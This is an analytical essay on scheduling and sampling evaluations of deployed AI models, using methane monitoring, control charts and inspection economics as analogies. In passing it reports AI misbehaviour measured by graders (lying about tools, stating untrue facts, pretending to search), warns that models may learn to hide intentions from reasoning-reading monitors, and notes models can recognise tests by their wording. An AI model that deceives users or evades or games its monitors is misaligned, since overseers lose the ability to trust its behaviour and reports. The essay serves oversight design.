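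Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence at gas sites. Their continuous sensors recorded the concentration of methane in the air every minute but couldn't measure how much a site was emitting, so the team used them only to identify when emissions started and stopped. An algorithm detected sudden rises in the highest reading from any sensor on the site. Aircraft and drones supplied the emission rates. Over six months, the median gap between emission events was 1.1 days in one region and 1.9 days in the other.

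Suppose that events at a site last 4 hours on average, with gaps of 44 hours between them, so that events take up one twelfth of the time. If aircraft measure 100 kilograms an hour during events and 5 at other times, the average is

(100 × 1/12) + (5 × 11/12) = 12.9 kilograms an hour

or 113 tonnes a year. Applying a single reading to the whole year would give 876 tonnes if the aircraft arrived during an event and 44 tonnes if it didn't.

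Wang and colleagues propose drawing durations and gaps at random from those the sensors recorded, which gives a range as well as a total. They didn't check a yearly total against a known one, and their algorithm can't distinguish leaks from deliberate releases. The pairing also assumes that the events the aircraft measured were typical of those the sensors detected.

Continuous sensors also have gaps in their data, mainly because the wind can blow the gas away from them. Daniels and two colleagues developed a model that treats emissions during these gaps as unknown instead of assuming there were none. In blinded trials with controlled releases, the model underestimated emission durations by 4.9% overall, and 86.8% of its estimates were within a factor of two of the true duration. On a working site in the Appalachian Basin, ignoring the gaps led to duration estimates that were up to 65 times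 too short for some emissions.

A presentation of the method, *Estimating methane emission durations on oil and gas sites*, shows the effect on one aerial reading of 9.6 kilograms an hour:

| Assumed duration | Hours | Methane (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Only while sensors detected gas | 1.78 | 17.1 |
| Average of possible durations | 10.2 | 97.9 |
| Longest possible duration | 18.8 | 180.5 |
| Since the previous flight, 3 months earlier | 2,190 | 21,024 |

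Even with the gaps, the monitor narrowed the upper limit by a factor of more than 100. EEMDL's *Emissions Event Statistics Tool and Datasets* lists other reasons for missing data, including equipment downtime, too little sunlight and leaks too small for the sensors to detect. A useful log therefore distinguishes hours when the monitor detected nothing from hours when it could not have detected anything.

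### Sampling real conversations

For a deployed model, the closest equivalent of a continuous monitor is an automated grader that reads a random sample of conversations. The most detailed published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which graded about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026 and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, and in 322.3 of every 100,000 it stated as fact something its own reasoning indicated was untrue.

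For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. This is direct evidence that a test at launch can't represent the rates in the months that follow. Some of the variation is probably chance, since a misbehaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only two or three times in a week of 50,000 conversations. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these weeks, so the weekly figures don't describe a fixed system.

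The team also tried to forecast each new model's rates of misbehaviour. They took users' conversations with the previous model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement and graded it. The obvious alternative is to assume that the new model's rate will be the same as the previous model's. The table compares the two methods for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with rates given per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4.

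| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast from replayed conversations | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

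Replaying conversations was more accurate than carrying forward for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better overall. Where the rate had changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. These are the cases in which carrying forward is most misleading, though nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for the calculator trick, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error from using the previous model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for a developer that wants to retest an old version on saved conversations. But the team checked the GPT-5.4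 forecasts only on conversations from 7 to 21 days after launch, so the results don't show how accurate a forecast is after six months.

The graded sample also left out business customers, outside software that calls the models, the Codex programming tool, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out, so a jailbreak that spread mainly among programmers might never have appeared in it. Outsiders have even less data, but Williams and colleagues found that replaying public WildChat conversations still gave useful forecasts. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

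Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The 3/n bound would put the rate of any missed kind below about 1 in 230,000. They claim only to have ruled out rates above about 1 in 35,000, because they assume that their audit needs ten examples to recognise a new pattern and allow for up to ten patterns. Even this weaker claim depends on the audit never missing a pattern that appears ten times.

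OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the running example, the ordinary rate of 1 failure per million sessions is below that limit, but the burst rate of 50 per million is well above it. A developer that graded a random 100,000 sessions every week would find about 5 failures in each week of the burst and about one every ten ordinary weeks. It would almost certainly notice the burst and could date it to within a week or so, then run careful tests on the version and requests involved.

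The same sample can also be used to estimate the year's total failures. It covers a tenth of all sessions, so it would include about 15 of the year's 150 failures, and multiplying by ten gives 150, with a standard error of 37. The error from four exact quarterly tests was 230. Grading 5.2 million sessions a year would cost far more than four tests, though OpenAI's researchers have already graded about a quarter as many conversations.

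### No meter for catastrophe

A grader, like any safety test, measures only a proxy for catastrophic risk, whereas a methane sensor detects the harmful gas itself. To estimate the risk, the developer has to combine the number of failures with an assumed chance that each one leads to catastrophe, such as the 1 in 1,000 in the running example. If that chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then 150 failures imply a chance of catastrophe between 1.5% and 78%. Counting the failures more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

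Some catastrophic failures may be too rare to appear in any sample, so OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the worst behaviour. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it usually can't show how often the failure will happen.

The comparison with wind also fails because wind doesn't respond to where gas sensors are placed, whereas a criminal can evade monitoring by choosing a service that nobody monitors or spreading a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations. Williams and colleagues also warn that their graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may learn to hide their intentions. The hours or sessions without data may therefore be the riskiest, and in that case filling them with the average of the rest would make the total too low.

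### What an estimate should state

Readers can check an estimated total only if they know its period, its interpolation rule, its assumption about bursts and its range. After the four quiet quarterly tests, the developer in the running example could publish the following:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Period | 52 weeks, with 52 million logged sessions |
| Interpolation rule | Each quarterly result applies to 13 weeks |
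| Burst assumption | A 50% chance, before testing, of one two-week burst with 50 failures a week |
| Result | 97 serious failures expected, with a 46% chance that the year included a burst |
| Range | About 40 to 170 failures, at 95% probability |

The range combines the two possible years with the chance variation in each, and it holds only if the burst assumption is right. A developer that published "52 failures" from the same tests would instead be assuming that there were no bursts. An estimate of catastrophic risk should also give the assumed chance of disaster per failure, so that readers can substitute their own.

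*Estimating Methane Emissions from the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry* (Wigle and Béliveau, 2024) lists four sources of uncertainty in surveys of gas sites: unvisited sites, days without a visit, emissions the instrument missed and errors in the emissions it measured. For AI models, these correspond to untested products, untested weeks, failures the grader missed and failures it scored wrongly. The range for total risk should account for all four, but the table above covers only the untested weeks. Wigle and Béliveau also calculate how much each stage of sampling adds to the total uncertainty, which shows whether the next survey should cover more sites or more days.

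## How often, and when, should a system be tested?

Frequent testing costs money, while infrequent testing leaves a developer relying on old results. If the developer can estimate the cost of each in money, it can calculate the interval between tests that minimizes the total.

### The cheapest interval

Suppose that each test costs c and gives an exact reading. The developer sets its safeguards by that reading until the next test, while the true rate of risk drifts away from it. Let q be the variance that each week of drift adds, so that the variance s weeks after a test is qs. If the loss from acting on a wrong figure grows with the square of the error, the expected loss is kqs per week, where the loss weight k converts variance into money. The average of s over an interval of h weeks is h/2, so the total cost per week is

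c/h + kqh/2

The first term falls as h grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/h² + kq/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

h = √(2c / (kq))

Suppose a test costs $20,000 and kq is $2,500 per week squared, so each week without a test adds $2,500 to the weekly loss. The cheapest interval is then √(40,000 / 2,500), or 4 weeks.

| Interval | Testing, per week | Loss from old results, per week | Total |
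|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $20,000 | $1,250 | $21,250 |
| 2 weeks | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 4 weeks | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 8 weeks | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 26 weeks | $769 | $32,500 | $33,269 |

If q is four times as large, the optimal interval is 2 weeks. Four times the traffic has the same effect, because k is proportional to the number of sessions.

This formula is the second proposition in Zhang and Esposito's paper on the interviewing agent. They also give a version for inexact readings. If the variance of the error in each reading equals two weeks of drift, the cheapest interval in the example falls from 4 weeks to about 3.7, and the total cost rises to about $13,600 a week.

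Developers rarely know q well, but a testing interval twice or half the best length costs only 25% more. For the interviewing agent, the 95% interval for a week's movement runs from about half the central estimate to about twice it. If the true value were anywhere in that range, a firm that used the central estimate would pay at most 29% more than necessary.

The formula can also be used to find the value of kq that a given schedule implies. If a full risk assessment cost $1 million (an invented figure) and a developer carried one out every 26 weeks, that interval would be the cheapest only if kq were about $3,000. By the end of the half-year, relying on old results would be costing about $77,000 a week. A much larger true loss would justify more frequent assessments.

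### Changes that last until somebody finds them

Zhang and Esposito trace their reasoning to Acheson Duncan, who in 1956 worked out the most economical design for control charts. A control chart plots samples taken at intervals from a production line and sets off an alarm when a sample crosses a limit. Duncan and those who followed him model sudden jumps rather than smooth drift. In Deeb and Hryniewicz's version, *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (2004), a machine starts in good order, jumps to a worse state at a random moment and stays there until somebody corrects it.

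Let m be the number of jumps per week and L the loss per week while a jump goes unnoticed. Each jump goes unnoticed for h/2 weeks on average, so the loss is mLh/2 per week. This has the same form as before, with mL in place of kq. One jump every 20 weeks that costs $50,000 a week again gives an interval of 4 weeks. The interviewing agent's scores moved in a few steps, so this version probably fits that agent better than smooth drift does.

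Control-chart models also allow for faulty tests. If each test has a chance β of missing a jump, the average time before discovery is multiplied by (1 + β)/(1 − β). A test that misses half of all jumps triples that time, and the cheapest interval in the example falls to 2.3 weeks. False alarms lengthen the interval. If 5% of tests raise one and each costs $40,000 to investigate, the effective cost of a test rises to $22,000 and the cheapest interval to 4.2 weeks.

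Deeb and Hryniewicz compared their short formula for the inspection interval with exact solutions. In one case, the formula's interval was 16% too short, but this reduced the net gain from inspecting by less than 1%, so an approximate interval is enough, as it is with drift.

### Bursts and irreversible harm

A burst ends by itself, so a test after the burst prevents nothing. Suppose that bursts of length d occur m times a week and add a loss of L per week while they last. If tests are further apart than d, each burst has a d/h chance of containing one. The test comes halfway through the burst on average and, if the developer can stop the burst at once, saves d/2 weeks of loss. Subtracting the cost of testing gives a net benefit per week of

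(mLd²/2 − c) / h

If the bracket is negative, testing for bursts loses money at every interval longer than the burst's length, d. If it is positive, shortening the interval increases the benefit at least until tests are d apart. A developer should therefore test for bursts at intervals no longer than d, or find another way to catch them. Only intervals this short guarantee that a test falls inside each burst.

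In the running example, one two-week burst a year adds 98 serious failures. A $20,000 test pays for itself only if preventing a serious failure is worth more than about $10,600. If it is worth $50,000, testing about every six and a half days minimizes the combined cost of tests and failures. Both the break-even value and the interval assume that results arrive instantly. At the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied, reviewers typically signed off a recording about 7 days after the interview. With a week's delay, a test during a two-week burst prevents, on average, only a quarter as many failures as it would with instant results.

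The formula also fails for irreversible harm, because it assumes that the loss stops once the developer finds the problem. If somebody steals a model's weights, a test the following week can't undo the theft. Raising k to reflect a catastrophe doesn't fix this. A loss 1,000 times as large shortens the interval by a factor of 32, from 4 weeks to 21 hours, but the theft could still happen in the first hour after a test.

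A rule from maintenance engineering suits such harms better. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) describes choosing the next inspection so that the chance of failure before it stays below a limit, Q. Suppose that a test and the repairs that follow it reduce the weekly hazard of a catastrophe to zero, and that the hazard then rises by 1 in 10,000 each week. The expected number of catastrophes in an interval of h weeks between tests is then 0.0001 × h²/2. If Q is 0.1%, the system needs a test about every 4.5 weeks, and the chance of a catastrophe over a whole year is about 1.2%. With tests every 26 weeks, the yearly chance would be 6.5%.

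The rule is useful only if testing resets the hazard. With the running example's constant hazard of 0.15 a year, testing every three and a half weeks would keep the chance at about 1% per interval, but it would still be 14% over the year. For harm that can happen as soon as people start using a model, the important test is the one before use begins, and later tests can't replace it, however frequent they are.

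### Testing has to be able to change something

Zhang and Esposito's first proposition is that evaluation does not reduce losses if its results cannot affect repairs. For example, a developer wastes money on testing if it will release a model on 1 March whatever the tests show and cannot change it afterwards.

They illustrate the value of a finding with an example in which a firm has two possible faults. Exactly one is real and costs 10 units, and each repair costs 1. If the firm can make only one repair, it has to guess without a test, and gains 5 − 1 = 4 on average. With a test it gains 10 − 1 = 9, so the test is worth 5. If the firm can make both repairs, it gains 10 − 2 = 8 without a test, so the test is worth only 1. If it can't make any repairs, the test is worth nothing.

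Slow repairs may have been a bigger problem for the interviewing firm than a lack of information. It received new findings about every fortnight, but logged only three updates to the live agent between late March and late August. It logged none between 12 April and 16 July, so a fault discovered in late April could have waited 11 weeks for a logged fix. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Zhang and Esposito caution that the log would look the same if the firm had a policy of bundling many changes into a few updates. Still, a firm in this position would probably gain more from faster repairs than from weekly tests.

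The proposition concerns the firm's own losses. But publishing a result also lets customers or regulators act on it, so a test can be worthwhile even when the developer has already decided what to do.

### Fixed or random dates

Evenly spaced tests keep information freshest for a given budget. With fully random timing, where the chance of a test in the next hour is always the same, some gaps are much longer than average, and most of the year falls inside the long gaps. The table uses the example's costs and an average of one test every four weeks.

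| Schedule | Average age of latest result | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Every 4 weeks | 2 weeks | $10,000 |
| A random moment in each four-week block | 2.3 weeks | $10,833 |
| Two weeks without tests, then random timing that averages two more weeks | 2.5 weeks | $11,250 |
| Fully random | 4 weeks | $15,000 |

Fully random tests also catch a two-week burst only 39% of the time, against 50% for tests at four-week intervals.

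The case for random dates is that people behave differently when they know an inspection is coming. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality depends partly on hidden effort. With fixed dates, the firm is tempted to try hard just before an inspection and relax afterwards. In the model, fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random dates are best when it mainly wants the firm to keep up its effort. When both matter, the best policy is to leave each firm alone for a set time after an inspection, then inspect some firms as soon as that time ends and the rest at random dates.

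American air pollution data show the behaviour that the model predicts. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to check places where official monitors ran every sixth day, and found that air quality was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of exceeding the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

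Finnish food inspectors find more problems when they arrive unannounced. According to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, 50.6% of announced inspections earned the top grade, compared with 37.8% of unannounced ones. Grade C, a poor result, was given in 6.5% of announced inspections and 16.2% of unannounced ones. Poor grades for storage hygiene were nine times as common in unannounced inspections. Inspectors may tend to surprise businesses they already distrust, which would exaggerate the difference. Dairies were an exception and did slightly better when inspectors came without warning.

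*Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, however, cites a trial in Danish hospitals in which unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems, though the trial didn't examine their effect on safety culture. American hospitals have had unannounced accreditation visits since 2006, and Australia now requires assessments at short notice.

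Surprise inspections may matter most for things people can fix quickly, which would explain all these results. A food company can clean a storeroom overnight, but a hospital can't retrain its staff in a few days. An AI developer could switch on an expensive monitor or add human reviewers for the week of an inspection, so outside evaluators have good reason to check safeguards at random times. Developers can't change a model's capabilities nearly as fast, so capability tests could keep fixed dates. Random dates also don't stop a model from recognising a test by its wording.

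Choosing at random has its own drawback, because it ignores what the inspector already suspects. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspections at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The paper's simulations suggest that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about who was polluting.

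### Tests triggered by a change or a warning

A developer can test after each logged change instead of on a fixed schedule. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several occasions for a new test, including longer context windows, additional training for a specific field, and new tools such as web search. It also lists outside events, such as the release of better agent software or the discovery of a new way around safeguards.

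Testing after each update catches faulty updates soon after they take effect, but it depends on a complete log of updates. The interviewing agent's largest shift came seven weeks after a logged update, so this schedule would not have shown when it happened. Effects can also be delayed. The agent's critical failures peaked about four weeks after the April update, which suggests running a second test some weeks after a major change.

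The trigger also has to concern the system in use. On 23 April, the supplier of the agent's underlying model launched a new version, but the firm kept running the old one. The stability index hardly changed, so a test prompted by that launch would probably have found nothing new.

A warning signal, such as a rise in user complaints, can catch bursts that no log would show. Suppose complaints rise in 80% of bursts and also cause four false alarms a year. With one burst a year, a developer who tests after each alarm runs about five tests a year and catches 80% of bursts. Five evenly spaced tests would catch a two-week burst only 19% of the time.

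The latest test result can also signal when to test next. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) models charts on which the wait before the next sample depends on the last one. In *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024), the wait shortens as the worst damage approaches the failure level, but it is never less than the time staff need to prepare. If the longest wait were 12 weeks, a simple version of this rule would call for a test after 6 weeks when damage is at half the failure level, and after just over a week when it is at 90%.

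River scientists use storms to trigger sampling for the same reason, since floods carry much of the load. But Worrall and colleagues report that Cassidy and Jordan overestimated the total when they added flood samples to their calculation. This can happen in the running example, where four quarterly readings of 1 failure a week and two triggered readings of 50 average 17.3, which gives 901 failures a year instead of 150. The developer has to apply the triggered readings only to the two weeks of the burst. Worrall and colleagues also consider methods that use triggered samples unsuitable for many national programmes, which sample on a regular timetable.

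| Timing | What it catches | What it misses | Who could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Drift and lasting jumps | Most bursts shorter than the interval | A developer that prepares for the date |
| Random dates | Drift, lasting jumps and lapses between announced dates | Most short bursts, and changes during an unusually long gap | A developer that gets advance notice or can delay access |
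| Logged change | Faults caused by updates | Unlogged changes, slow drift and new tricks by users | A developer that calls a change minor or splits it into small ones |
| Warning signal | Bursts that users or monitors notice | Harm that nobody reports | Attackers who avoid the signal, or a developer that sets the alarm too high |

Different schedules miss different faults, so a developer can combine them. Triggered tests can catch most of the obvious faults, and a few tests on other dates can show how much the triggered tests miss.

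### Many light tests or a few thorough ones

Automated tests can be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that its cheapest benchmark for AI agents cost $13 per evaluation on average. According to *CFAgentBench* (2026), rerunning a set of construction-finance tasks on each new frontier model would cost about $35 to $57. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Long tasks cost more. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a set of software problems with images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model. These figures cover computing or access fees but not the staff who design the tests and interpret the results. The benchmarks also mostly measure ability, not safety.

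At $800 a test, the formula gives an interval of 0.8 weeks instead of 4. *EarlyEval* could lower the price further by stopping a run once its outcome is predictable. But the formula assumes that the $800 test measures the same thing as the $20,000 one.

The AI Security Institute divides its tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
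| Standard | Adds manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks and some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying result on a light test triggers a deeper test. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that light tests have low accuracy and may not show a model's full capability. It also says that researchers don't yet know how well one tier can serve as a proxy for the next.

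Repeating a light test helps only if its misses are independent. Suppose the test misses half of all dangerous changes. If every run has a fresh 50% chance of finding a change, ten runs will all miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if the test lacks the questions that would reveal half of these changes, ten runs will still miss that half. Control-chart models usually assume independent misses, but repeatedly putting a fixed set of questions to an unchanged model is closer to the second case.

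Repeating a test reveals inconsistency. In *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.67 on single attempts but 0.38 when it had to succeed five times in a row. A safety test with one attempt per question could likewise miss that a model sometimes complies with a request it usually refuses.

Evaluators often don't have enough time for thorough tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published access times, using an AI model for research and checking some entries by hand. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to formally assess that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks.

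The results of a thorough test are therefore already old when they arrive. If a quarterly test takes four weeks, the developer relies on findings that are 4 to 17 weeks old. With a weekly automated test that takes three days, the findings are 3 to 10 days old.

A developer with $260,000 a year could buy 13 thorough tests at $20,000 each, or 10 thorough tests and a light one every week for about $242,000. With the mixture, the thorough tests would be 5.2 weeks apart instead of 4, which adds $1,500 a week to the loss from old results. If the weekly tests could detect half of all bursts like the one in the running example, they would make up for this added loss as long as preventing a serious failure was worth more than about $2,100. The mixture is the better purchase unless the light tests miss nearly all bursts. It also lets the developer compare both kinds of test on the same model and measure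 what the light ones miss.

### The case for continuous evaluation

As the cost of a test approaches zero, the cheapest interval between tests does too. Continuously evaluating a sample of real use leaves no gap between tests for a burst to fall into and no test date to prepare for. It can also detect changes that nobody logged. Anthropic, for example, decided to test its production systems continuously after its earlier evaluations missed faults.

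One objection to continuous evaluation is that it measures shallower things. A grader that reads conversations can count bad answers, but it can't discover an ability that no user has tried to draw out. Finding such an ability requires experts to spend days attacking the model, or an experiment that compares people working with and without the model. Anthropic dropped its three-month limit partly to allow time for such work. Staff who watch a number every day can also end up improving that number at the expense of whatever it leaves out.

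How much this matters depends on whether the shallow measure and the serious risk rise and fall together. They didn't around the interviewing agent's April update, when average quality improved while critical failures became more common. Continuous monitoring is most useful for counting failures that a developer already knows how to recognise and for deciding when to start a deeper test, but it is a poor reason to run fewer deep tests.
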